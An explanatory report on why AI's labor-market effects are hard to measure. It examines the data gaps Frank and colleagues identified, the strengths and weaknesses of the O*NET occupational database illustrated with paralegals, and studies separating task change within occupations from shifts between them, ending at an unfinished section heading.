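# Why it is hard to measure what AI does to work: missing data on changing occupations and untested models of which skills AI assists or replaces

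## What would have to be measured, and what stands in the way?

Researchers disagree widely about how artificial intelligence (AI) changes what people do in their jobs, how many jobs there are and what they pay. One group of economists thinks that AI will change employment little in the next few years. Other economists, and several of the companies that build the most advanced AI, warn that large effects could arrive within one to five years, according to *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a paper from GovAI, an AI policy research institute. Part of this disagreement is about the future, and no data could settle it today. But researchers also disagree about what has already happened, in large part because it is hard to measure. *Toward understanding the impact of artificial intelligence on labor* (Frank, Autor and colleagues, 2019) reported that the field lacked both good data on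 how work changes and tested models of which skills machines replace and which they make more valuable.

### One occupation and its parts

An occupation is a category of jobs that official statistics treat as one kind of work. Frank and colleagues used paralegals, who assist lawyers, as an example. O*NET OnLine's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, a page of the US Department of Labor's occupational database, lists immigration paralegals, legal clerks, litigation paralegals and real estate paralegals under a single code. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, a career guidance page, gives a total of 376,200 jobs in 2024, about three quarters of them in legal services. The bureau puts the median pay at $62,890 a year in May 2025.

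A task is a unit of work. The bureau lists eight typical duties for paralegals, including researching laws that bear on a case, drafting contracts and calling witnesses to schedule depositions. A skill is a capability that a worker can use in many tasks. A paralegal needs organizational skill both to keep track of case files and to schedule a week of interviews. The distinction matters because AI takes over or speeds up tasks, while workers carry skills from one job to the next. A paralegal who no longer drafts confirmation letters can still use clear writing skills to explain research to an attorney.

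Augmentation means that AI helps with work that a person still does and is responsible for. If a paralegal asks an AI system for relevant precedents, reads them, discards the bad ones and gives the rest to an attorney, the system has augmented the paralegal. Replacement, which many researchers call automation or substitution, means that AI does work that a person did before. It can happen to one task without ending the job. It can also look like augmentation from another worker's point of view. If an attorney who used to send research to a paralegal now does it alone with an AI system, the system assists the attorney, but the paralegal loses a task.

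Within-occupation change happens when an occupation's tasks and skills change but its name and code stay the same. Paralegals who used to write first drafts and now check drafts written by AI are still paralegals in every official count. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) makes the same point about lawyers, analysts and engineers, whose numbers can hold steady while they move from producing routine output to evaluating AI's output. The paralegal code also covers different mixes of tasks at any one time. The bureau notes that a paralegal in a small firm may work on all aspects of a case from start to finish, while one in a larger firm may work on a particular phase.

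### From what AI can do to what happens to jobs

Between a new AI system and a change in paralegals' employment lie several steps, and researchers observe each of them with different data.

Measurement starts with what AI can do, which developers and outside researchers test using benchmarks, sets of problems with scored answers. Economists then turn these capabilities into exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could affect. Nobody has firmly connected the tests to the workplace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that even benchmarks built from real work tasks may not reliably predict effects on employment or wages. Exposure scores also go out of date quickly. In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics combined five outside measures into the official categories described in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, but three of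 the five are based on AI capabilities from no later than mid-2023. The bureau also says its categories do not distinguish between AI assisting workers and replacing them.

Statisticians also have to measure adoption, which they track through surveys of firms and workers and records of what companies buy. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026) collects estimates of the share of US businesses that used AI in 2025, which range from 9 to 78 percent. Much of the spread comes from different definitions of what counts as using AI. When the Census Bureau reworded a question in November 2025 to cover AI in any business function, not only in producing goods and services, the share of firms that reported using AI rose from 10 to 17 percent. The 78 percent figure comes from a survey of executives that counted robots and autonomous vehicles as AI-related technologies. In the same survey,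 54 percent of US firms used language models to generate text.

Researchers lack data on AI adoption by occupation. These percentages describe firms, so they don't show whether paralegals, for example, use AI. The two federal surveys that researchers use for employment by occupation, the Current Population Survey and the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, contain no questions about AI. Researchers usually substitute exposure scores, which treats work that AI could affect as work that it does affect. They have not settled on common definitions of exposure, usage and adoption, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, so a finding may depend heavily on the definition used.

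Researchers trying to measure which tasks change when a firm adopts AI lack a repeated record of how people in the same occupation divide their time, with AI and without it. Occupational databases such as O*NET list the tasks of each occupation, but they may not keep up with changes in the work. Usage data, the records of what people ask AI systems to do, are more current, but *Position* (2026), a review of the obstacles to predicting AI's impact on labor, describes many of these records as proprietary, inconsistently logged or embedded in larger IT systems. From a law firm's request for a draft contract alone, it is hard to tell whether a paralegal or an attorney made it, or who would have written the draft a few years earlier. Goldschlag reports from a Census Bureau survey that, among firms that use AI, 44 percent augment workers with it, 10 percent use it to replace tasks and 11 percent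 have created tasks. Those answers distinguish augmentation from replacement, but they don't show whose tasks changed or by how many hours.

Data on skills usually come from job advertisements, which describe what employers want but not which skills workers already have or where workers go when demand for those skills falls. *Occupational Convergence or Divergence?* (2026), a network analysis of skill demand between December 2025 and May 2026, acknowledges that its data cover neither the supply of skills nor actual moves between jobs, so its claims about mobility remain inferences. Six months of data also cannot reveal a trend. Evidence is scarcer in some countries than in others. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) states that India has little rigorous research on which bundles of skills employers are automating and which they are augmenting, apart from what employers and vendors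 report about themselves. The paper presents its own classification as a hypothesis to test.

Jobs and pay, at the end of the chain, are the best measured. Governments survey households and employers, and payroll companies hold records on millions of workers. The Current Population Survey reaches more than 65,000 US households a month, but Goldschlag still considers it unsuitable for studying groups such as programmers aged 22 to 25. The larger problem is that researchers can only estimate, not observe, what would have happened to employment without AI.

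Recent job counts show how hard it is to measure AI's effect. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed* (2026) reported that employment in 18 occupations the bureau had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent. AI may not be the reason, since those occupations may differ from the rest in other ways, such as how many of their workers can do the job from home. US legal employment reached a record high in October 2026 after adding 2,400 jobs that month, according to Law360's *US Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October*, but that total covers the whole sector and could hide a fall among paralegals. In Britain, paralegal vacancies have dropped by more than 60 percent since 2023, according to an analysis in The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026). Vacancies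 measure hiring, though, and employers may advertise less because of AI, because business is slow or because fewer people are leaving.

Even complete data on every step would not be enough, because one step does not determine the next. In a hypothetical firm, ten paralegals work a total of 400 hours a week, 100 of them on legal research. If AI halves the time research takes, it saves 50 hours a week, the equivalent of one and a quarter full-time jobs. The partners could let someone go, take on more cases, or have the paralegals interview more witnesses. The effect on employment depends on which they choose, even though the change in the research task is the same in each case.

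The Bureau of Labor Statistics faces a version of this problem across the whole economy. In the technical note to its *Employment Projections* (2026), it explains that if AI raised productivity equally in all industries, its method would project more output and the same employment. Unequal gains would change the employment figures, but the bureau has no data on how the gains differ between industries. It therefore assumes that technology will progress about as it has in the past, and it acknowledges that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster. Researchers also need a model, as well as data, to work out how changes in tasks affect jobs.

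### The barriers that Frank and colleagues named

Frank and colleagues list three barriers in the abstract of their 2019 paper. The first is a lack of good data about the nature of work, in particular about how the requirements of occupations change. The second is a lack of "empirically informed models" of what happens at the level of skills, where a machine may substitute for one human skill and complement another. The third is poor understanding of how AI interacts with the wider economy and its institutions, such as migration to cities and international trade policy.

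The body of the paper regroups these barriers under the headings "sparse skills data", "limited modeling of resilience" and "places in isolation", and lists remedies for each. These headings match the abstract only loosely, and the differences affect any assessment of how much of the program later researchers have carried out.

One obstacle is the lack of detailed data on skills. Standard labor statistics record wages and employment, so researchers have often used pay or schooling as a stand-in for skill. Frank and colleagues show the problem by comparing civil engineers with doctors. Both earn high wages for nonroutine mental work that requires years of education and a professional certificate, but hardly any of their skills transfer from one profession to the other, and they are likely to work with different technologies. A model based only on wages and education would predict that AI affects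 both in the same way. To improve the data, the paper proposes classifications of skills that adapt as work changes, more frequent data collection, and links between new technologies and the skills they threaten, for which patents might provide early evidence. It also recommends using résumés and job advertisements from career websites. Because companies own this material and it contains personal information, Frank and colleagues suggest giving researchers access through a secure environment similar to Social Science One, a partnership between academics and industry.

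A model of skill substitution would predict whether AI replaces or augments a paralegal's ability to do research. Resilience, as the paper uses the word, is how well a labor market keeps people in work after demand for a skill falls. Frank and colleagues want researchers to study labor markets that are out of equilibrium, map which skills depend on one another, connect that map to the moves workers make between jobs, and relate those moves to the economic resilience of cities. They also propose borrowing models from other fields, especially ecology. They sketch a network in which each occupation is a point, lines join occupations that need similar skills, and workers who lose their jobs can move along those lines. In ecosystems, the density of such connections helps determine how much damage the system can take before it reaches a tipping point and collapses. The paper suggests that employment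 in cities may have similar tipping points.

Frank and colleagues used O*NET to calculate which skills characterize paralegals and found that they share many of these with human resource specialists, who also rely on social skills that machines do not easily take over. Human resources might therefore suit paralegals whose jobs disappear. But the calculation compares two descriptions in a database. It does not follow paralegals who made the move or estimate whether AI will replace paralegals. The paper's list of remedies also includes no direct test of which skills AI replaces and which it augments. The nearest item, linking new technologies to susceptible skills, is listed under data. The paper does discuss bank tellers, whose numbers rose as cash machines spread, but as evidence that a model must connect changes within a job to changes in demand for what the job produces.

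The third heading covers the wider economy only in terms of geography. National averages hide differences between local labor markets. O*NET also averages over regions, so it lists the same skills for a software developer in Silicon Valley and one in a small town. Frank and colleagues expect the effects of technology to differ by place too. They write that the AI that augments well-paid mental work is more common in large cities, while the physical, low-wage tasks that robots most readily replace are more common in small cities and rural areas. They recommend identifying the skills of each local economy, measuring how the same technology affects different places, tracing how cities depend on one another for labor, and using those connections to study the resilience of the national economy. Their list of remedies doesn't address institutions or trade policy, which the abstract mentions.

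National figures can differ widely from local ones, and projections for paralegals give a rough idea of how much. In O*NET OnLine's *California Employment Trends*, the occupation is projected to grow 12 percent in California, from 39,300 jobs in 2022 to 44,100 in 2032, but hardly at all nationally, from 376,200 in 2024 to 376,800 in 2034. Some of the gap may not reflect location, because the two projections come from different sources and start in different years, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics has since published newer national projections. Better local figures are hard to get. Goldschlag found that the Census Bureau withholds about 28 percent of the state-level results of its biweekly business survey to protect confidentiality. Some states are working on their own figures. EDD, California's employment department, is combining the state's job data with measures of AI exposure. The problem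 is larger between countries, because their economies and education systems are structured differently. *Artificial Intelligence and work*, Deranty and Corbin's (2022) review of research from across the social sciences, reports that many researchers doubt whether findings from one country apply to another.

### How much the 2019 paper established

Frank and colleagues present their paper, which the journal labeled a "Perspective", as a summary of insights from a workshop on innovation, cities and the future of work. It contains some calculations, mostly as illustrations, and none of them measures what AI did to a job. One reproduces the finding that employment has shifted from middle-wage occupations toward low-wage and high-wage ones. Another compares US productivity with median income, which grew in step until around 2000. Others cover the overlap of skills in O*NET and the growth in searches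 for Python programming tutorials. For evidence that technology has eliminated jobs, Frank and colleagues cite other people's studies of industrial robots, which found losses in US manufacturing and none in Germany. Their proposals about skill networks and resilience are arguments, and they word them that way.

The paper also claims that poor data allow pessimists and optimists to coexist. In its account, pessimists estimate how many jobs are at risk from the work that machines can take over. Optimists point out that jobs adapt, that efficiency creates demand, and that new industries appear, as motels, gas stations and fast food did when cars replaced horses. Both processes can happen at the same time. Which has the larger effect in a given occupation depends on the skills that AI takes over and on the demand for those that remain, and the data are thinnest on these points. If paralegal employment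 stays flat for five years, pessimists can interpret that as a delay before the losses and optimists as adaptation. A yearly record of paralegals' tasks would help to decide between these interpretations by showing whether paralegals spent fewer hours on research and whether other work had filled the time.

This argument is reasonable, but Frank and colleagues do not test it. They say only that shortcomings in the data "may help explain" why predictions vary so much, and they do not rerun any forecast with finer data to see whether the range narrows. The two best-known estimates, which put 47 percent and 9 percent of US employment at risk, came from different methods, so better data alone might not have made them agree.

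Deranty and Corbin raise the more basic problem that researchers have never agreed on what a skill is. The word once referred mainly to craft knowledge but now also covers social and emotional abilities, and even commitment to one's work. Counting skills more often would not resolve this disagreement. Sociologists who watch people at supposedly routine jobs also often find that the work is not routine. Deranty and Corbin further doubt that descriptions of existing jobs can be used to forecast the tasks AI will create. Frank and colleagues partly agree. Because technological change is so hard to predict, they advise policymakers to plan for resilience to unexpected scenarios rather than rely only on models of where the economy will eventually settle.

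## How well does the main occupational database record what workers do?

O*NET, the source of Frank and colleagues' data on paralegal skills, is the main public database on what people in the United States do at work. *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025) describes how economists have used it to estimate how many jobs could move abroad, be done from home or be affected by language models. Researchers have also matched conversations with AI systems to O*NET's lists to sort them by type of work. A flaw in the database can therefore affect studies that otherwise have little in common.

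### From the Dictionary of Occupational Titles to O*NET

The US Department of Labor published the first Dictionary of Occupational Titles in 1939 to help its employment service match job seekers with vacancies. Government analysts visited workplaces, interviewed workers and eventually rated more than 12,000 job titles for training, physical demands and other features. According to *The O\*NET content model* (Handel, 2016), this system lost support because visits took so much time and money that analysts copied most ratings in the 1977 edition from earlier editions, some of them from the 1950s. The analysts had also visited too many factories and chosen workplaces by convenience.

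An advisory panel that began meeting in 1990 recommended surveying workers instead and cutting the number of occupations to fewer than 1,000. O*NET's staff began the surveys in 2001 but did not reach every occupation until 2008. In the meantime, they filled the gaps with old Dictionary ratings recoded into the new categories.

O*NET's content model sets out what the database records about each occupation. For years it had six parts: the traits of workers, the skills and knowledge they need, the experience they need, the activities and conditions of the work, the occupation's own tasks and tools, and its pay and outlook. In May 2026 the program regrouped this material under the headings Worker, Job and Market, according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026). Most items are the same for every occupation, so researchers can compare a paralegal with a plumber, but each occupation has its own list of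 tasks. Meisenbacher and colleagues count more than 20,000 task statements in all. O*NET links them to broader work activities.

To survey paralegals, for example, O*NET's staff identify industries that employ many of them, draw a random sample of employers and ask them to pass questionnaires to randomly chosen paralegals. Each worker completes a checklist of the occupation's tasks and only part of the full set of questionnaires, which takes about half an hour. Handel cites an estimate that 70 percent of eligible employers took part and 65 percent of their workers replied, so about 46 percent of the intended sample answered. O*NET's *Supporting Statement Part A* (2024) proposed experiments with incentives to raise response rates. The program also surveys experts on an occupation.

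Trained analysts rate the skills and abilities each occupation needs, using written information and without visiting a workplace. Workers found the questions too abstract, so they no longer rate skills and have never rated abilities in the main surveys. An O*NET appendix shows that eight analysts rated each occupation on 35 skills in a recent cycle.

O*NET OnLine's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* defines the measures. Importance runs from 1 to 5. Level, meaning how much of a skill the job requires, runs from 0 to 7. Relevance is the percentage of workers who say that a task is part of their job. The website converts importance and level to a scale from 0 to 100 with the formula S = 100 × (O − L) / (H − L), where O is the original rating and L and H are the lowest and highest possible ratings. An importance of 3 becomes 50, and a level of 5 becomes 71. A task counts as "core" if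 its relevance is at least 67 percent and its average importance is at least 3.

### What the paralegal entry contains

The five leading tasks for paralegals in O*NET's May 2022 release had these ratings:

| Task | Importance (0–100) | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare affidavits and correspondence, and maintain files | 86 | Several times a day |
| Prepare legal documents such as briefs, wills and contracts | 84 | Daily |
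| Prepare for trial, for example by organizing exhibits | 79 | More than once a year |
| Investigate the facts and law of cases | 78 | More than once a month |
| Meet clients and other professionals | 77 | More than once a week |

Importance ratings are a poor guide to how much time workers spend on a task. Drafting documents and preparing for trial differ by only five points in importance, but paralegals draft documents every day and prepare for trial perhaps a few times a year. A researcher who weights tasks by importance to estimate how much of the job AI could affect would give the two almost equal weight. Frequency data helps, but it doesn't show how long each task takes, and the entry doesn't list hours.

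WageDex's *Legal Occupations*, a page that reproduces O*NET's ratings, lists the importance of writing as 4.0 out of 5, reading comprehension and active listening as 3.9, and speaking as 3.6. A separate level rating shows how much of a skill an occupation needs. O*NET OnLine lists a speaking level of 54 out of 100 for paralegals and 70 for lawyers. The scale includes examples to help raters: greeting tourists is at 28, interviewing job applicants at 57 and arguing before the Supreme Court at 85.

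The entry also shows how hard it is to detect changes in work using O*NET. In the May 2022 release, the second task in the table began "Prepare legal documents". By 2026, the version on O*NET OnLine began "Prepare, edit, or review legal documents". The new wording may reflect the change that many people expect from AI, in which paralegals write fewer drafts and check more of them, or an editor may have corrected a description that was always too narrow. Because the new wording combines three activities under one rating, even a later survey could not show whether paralegals were reviewing more and preparing less.

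### How all 923 occupations can be "updated" every year

Each year from 2022 to 2025, O*NET updated all 923 occupations for which it collects data, according to its own table. But it counts an occupation as updated when any one of its fields changes, even if the rest stay the same, so critics are also right to call O*NET slow.

According to the release notes in O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*, the program issued new lists of related occupations for all 923 occupations in 2022 and revised the lists in 2024 and 2025. In 2023 it used machine learning to produce new profiles of the interests that suit each occupation. From 2022 to 2025, it released new task ratings for 80, 90, 80 and 78 occupations, a total of 328. At that pace, updating the task ratings for all 923 would take about eleven years, whereas Handel described a five-year cycle. The August 2026 release had new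 task ratings for 205 occupations, and at that faster pace a full update would take four and a half years.

| Field | Source | Occupations updated |
|---|---|---|
| Task ratings | Surveys of workers and experts | 78 in 2025, 205 in 2026 |
| Work activities and work context | Surveys of workers and experts | 78 in 2025, 177 in 2026 |
| Skills and abilities | Analysts | 78 in 2025, 157 in 2026 |
| Related occupations | Machine learning, with analysts' review | 923 in December 2025 |
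| Work styles, such as dependability | AI combined with experts | 891 in December 2025 |
| Interests | Machine learning combined with experts | 871 in February 2026 |

Software lists change more often, because the program draws on job advertisements to revise them.

Some of the yearly updates contain no new information about work. Javalagi and Dahlke (2026) based the 871 new interest profiles in *Updates to Occupational Interest Profiles and High-Point Codes for the O\*NET Program* on data already in the previous August's version of O\*NET. An occupation can therefore have a profile dated 2026 even if the staff last surveyed its workers many years ago. Researchers who want to know how current a rating is need the date of that field, not the release date.

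### Why O*NET is weak at measuring change

Small samples make all but large changes hard to detect. Meisenbacher and colleagues found an average of 71 observations per occupation. Handel's rough estimate for the first complete database was 39 respondents per question, since each worker answers only some of the questionnaires. Suppose O*NET surveys 71 paralegals, half of whom say they do a certain task, and surveys another 71 some years later. Even if both samples were random, the share would have to change by about 16 percentage points before a researcher could rule out chance at the usual 95 percent standard. The researcher would probably miss an increase from 50 to 60 percent.

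Collection dates also vary widely within a release. Meisenbacher and colleagues report that the oldest data in the version they used dated from 2006, nearly two decades before their paper. A researcher who compares two releases will therefore find no change in the occupations that the staff did not survey in between, even if the work changed. Suppose the true importance of some activity rose by 10 points in every occupation between the 2021 and 2025 releases. The surveys in those years reached at most 328 of the 923 occupations, so the database average would rise by no more than 3.6 points.

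O*NET's designers did not build it for comparisons over time. New ratings replace old ones, and the methods change. The National Academies' *Promising New Data and Research Methods*, a record of a 2007 workshop, lists obstacles to such comparisons raised by the sociologist Kenneth Spenner. He noted that analysts had supplied the earliest ratings and workers the later ones, and that the program had changed its list of occupations more than once in seven years. If one occupation splits into several, a researcher has to decide which of the new ones to compare with the old. He also asked whether raters could see earlier scores, since people who start from an old rating tend to keep it.

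Such breaks affect current research. *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital* (2025), a study of how skills build on one another, compares the 2005 and 2019 versions of O*NET. The 2005 version still contained recoded Dictionary ratings, and in 2008 analysts replaced workers in answering the skills questionnaire, so some of the difference between the two versions may reflect who did the rating.

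Even a small change in the database's rules can look like a change in work. Starting with its 2024 release, O*NET has kept a task on an occupation's list only if at least 25 percent of workers say it is relevant, up from 10 percent. Besides the 80 occupations with new ratings, the rule affected 466 task statements in another 228 occupations. Anyone who treated tasks dropped from the lists as evidence of automation would have included the effects of this rule change.

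The scales themselves are vague. The National Research Council's *Uses in Research* (2010), a chapter of an official review of O*NET, gives the example of the skill "systems evaluation", whose scale places evaluating the performance of a computer system above understanding why a client is unhappy with a product. The reviewers saw no reason why either task should require more of the skill. Handel found that importance and level ratings largely duplicate each other, with an average correlation of 0.92 across 161 items. He also found that only about 1.75 percent of level ratings were 5.5 or higher on the seven-point scale, probably because the examples near the top are so extreme. With the top of the scale almost unused, the ratings have little room to show that a demanding job has become more demanding.

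O*NET also rates every occupation on the same list of skills, which hides differences between them. It defines "installation" as installing equipment, machines, wiring or programs. Singulariki's *Installation*, a page that reproduces the 2026 ratings, gives this skill an importance of 2.8 out of 5 for both computer network support specialists and plumbers, with nearly equal levels of 3.1 and 3.0. But an AI system that can install a program cannot fit a pipe. O*NET's task statements are more specific. For example, O*NET OnLine's *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters* lists the installation of underground water pipes. But each of these statements belongs to a single occupation, so researchers cannot use them directly to compare occupations.

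A fixed list also has no place for a new skill. If paralegals become experts at finding errors in AI-written drafts, analysts would have to record that under an existing heading such as critical thinking. The program does revise its lists. In September 2026 it published a plan to expand its measures of working conditions from 57 to 81, adding ones such as remote work and electronic monitoring. The new measures will have no earlier ratings for comparison.

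Finally, O*NET publishes one national average per rating. Suppose that half of all paralegals rate legal research 5 for importance because attorneys delegate it to them, and the other half rate it 1 because attorneys in their firms now do it with AI. The average is 3, the same as if every paralegal had answered 3. Handel explains that O*NET treats such disagreement as measurement error, although it may be the most useful part of the data for a study of AI. Researchers can estimate the spread of answers from the published standard errors, but without individual answers they can't tell which workers differ or why. Handel also notes that O*NET's software lists don't show whether 5 or 95 percent of workers in an occupation use a given technology.

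### How new tasks enter the database

O*NET adds what it calls emerging tasks through a process that *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O*NET System* (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025) describes and revises. Workers and experts who complete a survey can write in tasks missing from the list. Reviewers then decide whether the suggestions justify a new task statement, and language-analysis software now automates some of the review. O*NET publishes the new statement as an emerging task and includes it in later surveys to find out how relevant, important and frequent the task is. The August 2026 release added or updated emerging tasks for 49 occupations.

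Workers can report changes that O*NET's staff didn't anticipate by suggesting new tasks, but only when the program surveys their occupation. A new task then waits for another survey to get its ratings. An "emerging" task is also new to the list but may not be new to the job. For example, Singulariki shows two emerging tasks for paralegals in 2026: requesting, reviewing and summarizing records for a case, and managing attorneys' calendars. Legal assistants were surely managing calendars long before language models existed.

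O*NET has no equivalent process for finding tasks in decline. A task that AI has taken over stays on the list until a new survey shows that too few workers still do it. The database is therefore better suited to finding tasks added to a job than tasks lost from it.

In 2025 the program tried a faster method for one technology, drones. It used ChatGPT and human experts to identify tasks involving drones in 55 occupations, without waiting for workers to write them in.

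### Are ratings made by AI safe to use in studies of AI?

So far the risk is limited, because exposure scores usually start from tasks, abilities or work activities, and people still supply almost all of those ratings. AI has been used mainly to rate work styles, which are traits such as integrity and attention to detail. But the program's 2026 report on working conditions presents its new definitions as a foundation for AI-assisted data collection, so the method may spread to parts of the database that now depend on surveys.

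If O*NET uses language models to produce its ratings, the ratings could miss the changes researchers are looking for. A language model learns about paralegals from text, including old job descriptions and probably O*NET itself. If paralegals' work changed last year and few people have written about it, the model is likely to describe the earlier job. Errors could also carry over from one step of a study to the next. Suppose a language model writes a task statement that makes the work sound tidier than it is, and a researcher then asks a similar model whether AI could do the task. The answer may be yes because of the tidy wording. A second model that agrees would add little evidence, since it may have learned from the same text.

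Switching from human to AI ratings also means that new ratings can't be compared directly with older ones. In its December 2025 release, O*NET introduced both a new list of work styles and a new way of rating them. O*NET names the method in its update log but leaves error rates to technical reports.

Human ratings are not a perfect standard either. *Are We Helping Workers Reskill for the Future of Work?* (2026) had experts match descriptions of online courses to O*NET skills. The experts' agreement was 0.35 on a measure where 1 is perfect, far below the usual threshold of 0.80. The paper uses this result to justify using a language model instead. A model may well be more consistent than a group of experts, but it can also make the same mistake every time. To test AI ratings for this purpose, researchers would have to compare them with new surveys in occupations where the work has recently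 changed. O*NET's files list the source of each rating, so researchers can leave out those made by AI and check whether their results hold.

### The case for O*NET

The National Research Council's reviewers knew of all these weaknesses except the AI ratings, and they still concluded that O*NET had no close substitute. It covers nearly the whole economy in a common format, and anyone can download it, so other researchers can check results based on it. They often cannot do this with results based on a company's private data.

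The sampling is also better than one would expect from the small numbers. Household surveys depend on people's own descriptions of their occupations, which vary in detail and quality. O*NET finds paralegals, for example, through their employers, so it is more likely to survey actual paralegals. The program checks how well raters agree and withholds ratings that are too imprecise. Older releases are now in an online archive, which partly answers the reviewers' complaint that researchers lacked access to them.

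Handel tested whether the ratings make sense by comparing them with wages in a survey of more than 220,000 workers. About 40 percent of the 239 items had a correlation with wages above 0.30. Items about data and information averaged 0.37, while physical items averaged close to zero, roughly as an economist would expect. Some results were odd, such as email use having a higher correlation with wages (0.46) than programming skill (0.27). Handel concluded that the flaws in the questions affected the ratings less than he might have expected, perhaps because workers who find a question confusing still give a sensible overall judgment of their job.

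This is good evidence that O*NET can rank occupations at one point in time, but not that it can detect change within an occupation. Lawyers need more skill in speaking than paralegals do, and ratings from 2010 would probably show that just as well as ratings from 2026. But the 2010 ratings would not show any effect AI has since had on either job. O*NET is therefore a reasonable source for a study of which occupations involve a lot of writing, but not for a study of whether paralegals write less than they did three years ago.

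### Surveys that repeat their questions

Some countries have repeatedly surveyed workers about their tasks. The National Research Council's reviewers point to a series of German employment surveys and the British Skills Survey, both of which had questioned new samples of workers over one or two decades. Each record describes one person, so if the questions stay the same, researchers can see what O*NET's averages cannot show: how many people in an occupation do a task in each round, and whether the change is concentrated among, say, younger workers or small firms.

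General worker surveys give less detail about each occupation than O*NET does. Paralegals hold roughly one in 450 US jobs, so a general survey of 20,000 workers would include about 45 of them, fewer than O*NET's average sample. These surveys are better at tracking broad groups, such as all office workers. They also question different people each time, so they cannot follow changes in one worker's tasks. The reviewers describe a similar trade-off within O*NET, which on a fixed budget can have larger samples, more occupations or more frequent surveys only by giving up some of the others.

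The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a survey of adult skills that lets researchers compare what workers can do with what their jobs require. *The risks and bottlenecks to automation in employment in Argentina* describes how the survey tests people's reading, mathematics and problem solving, and asks how they use reading, mathematics and computers at work and how much autonomy they have. Researchers can't make this comparison directly with an O*NET rating, such as a speaking level of 54, because no test scores workers on the same scale. Some of the OECD's questions come from a survey that Handel designed to ask about concrete facts, such as which kinds of mathematics people use, rather than abstract levels of skill. But the OECD has completed only two rounds, one between 2011 and 2018 and the other in 2022 and 2023, and the second ended too early to show much of what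 language models have changed.

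## How much do occupations change from within, and can job advertisements show it?

Economists who have measured both mostly find that work changes more within occupations than through shifts in employment between them. Researchers who only count how many people hold each job would therefore miss much of the change, which is why O\*NET's slowness to record changes within occupations matters.

### Two ways for average work to change

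Suppose researchers want to know how much writing people do at work. They can take the share of time that each occupation spends on writing, multiply it by the occupation's share of employment and add up the results. This average can rise because more people work in occupations that involve a lot of writing, or because occupations come to involve more of it. A standard formula separates the two:

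ΔT = Σ Δs · T̄ + Σ s̄ · ΔT

ΔT on the left is the change in the task's average intensity across the whole workforce. On the right, s is an occupation's share of employment and T is the intensity of the task in that occupation. Δ is the change between two dates, a bar is the average of the values at those dates, and Σ is the sum over all occupations. The sum containing Δs is the between-occupation part, and the sum containing s̄ is the within-occupation part.

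In a hypothetical economy with only sales staff and clerks, sales staff fall from 60 to 50 percent of employment, while the share of their time spent writing rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Clerks grow from 40 to 50 percent of employment and spend 0.8 of their time writing at both dates. The average share of time spent writing rises from 0.44 to 0.55, a change of 0.11. The between part is −0.1 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.055, and the within part is 0.55 × 0.1 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.055, so each is half of the change.

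Suppose a researcher has current employment figures but task data only from the first date. The researcher calculates 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50 for the later date and finds a rise of only 0.06. This misses nearly half of the true change, and the researcher could not detect the error from the data.

The split between change within occupations and shifts between them depends on how finely statisticians define occupations. If sales staff write more only because online sellers have replaced telephone sellers, a finer set of codes would count that as a shift between occupations. The within part also includes errors in measuring tasks. If a new questionnaire leads people to report more writing, the increase counts as change within occupations. A large within part can therefore reflect a change in work, a change in measurement, or both.

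### German workers and American newspapers

Spitz-Oener (2006), in *Technical change, job tasks, and rising educational demands*, used four rounds of the German employment surveys, from the late 1970s to the late 1990s. She sorted the tasks workers reported into five groups: nonroutine analytic, nonroutine interactive, nonroutine manual, routine cognitive and routine manual. A task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules. She found that occupations required more complex skills than in 1979, and that requirements had changed most in the occupations that were computerizing fastest. Changes in the content of occupations accounted for about 36 percent of the recent rise in the education level of the workforce.

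The task list in the German questionnaires shrank from as many as 121 items in 1979 to 13 in 1998–99, and many of the 13 were broader. Between the 1991–92 and 1998–99 rounds, the share of workers who reported giving advice rose from 17 to 54 percent, and it is hard to believe that work changed that much in seven years. A shorter list can also distort an index built from the share of listed tasks that a worker does. Someone who does two out of ten analytic tasks scores 20 percent. If two broad items replace the ten and the same person ticks both, the score rises to 100 percent.

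Spitz-Oener's comparison between occupations partly protects against this, because a new questionnaire could produce her result only if it affected rapidly computerizing occupations more than others. That could have happened, since the lists of office tasks changed too, so we can be more confident in the direction of her finding than in its size.

The United States has no comparable series of surveys, so for *The Evolution of Work in the United States*, Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2019) collected about 7.8 million job advertisements from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe*. They studied the years from 1950 to 2000, counting words that describe Spitz-Oener's five groups of tasks, along with words of similar meaning. Mentions of routine cognitive tasks fell from 2.0 to 0.9 per 1,000 words. Mentions of nonroutine analytic tasks rose from 2.9 to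 5.5, and those of nonroutine interactive tasks from 5.0 to 7.1.

In the main calculation, 88 percent of the change took place within job titles. Titles such as "icu nurse" are much narrower than official occupations, so the result is unlikely to come from broad codes that mix different jobs together.

Newspaper advertisements could have changed for reasons unrelated to work. Atalay and colleagues found no trend in the length of advertisements or in the number of words missing from the dictionary. They also checked whether unemployed people from some kinds of jobs had stopped using newspaper advertisements more than others, and whether the focus on large cities drove the results. Neither seemed to matter. They included synonyms so that a switch from "mathematics" to "quantitative" would not look like a new requirement.

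Changing fashions in how employers word advertisements are harder to rule out. An employer in 2000 might have asked for a "team player" to do a job that already required teamwork in 1950. But some of the results match what other researchers found by studying particular jobs. Managers' work, for instance, came to involve more coaching and team building, and the advertisements for machinists and cashiers also changed much as case studies would suggest. Wording alone is unlikely to explain the results for those jobs, though they are a small part of the labor market.

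*The nature of technological change 1960 2016* also finds that shifts within US occupations are often much larger than shifts between them. Within occupations, use of social skills grew and use of routine skills fell. Use of abstract skills rose in the first half of the period and fell in the second, so a trend measured in one period may not continue in the next.

### The United States from 2005 to 2015

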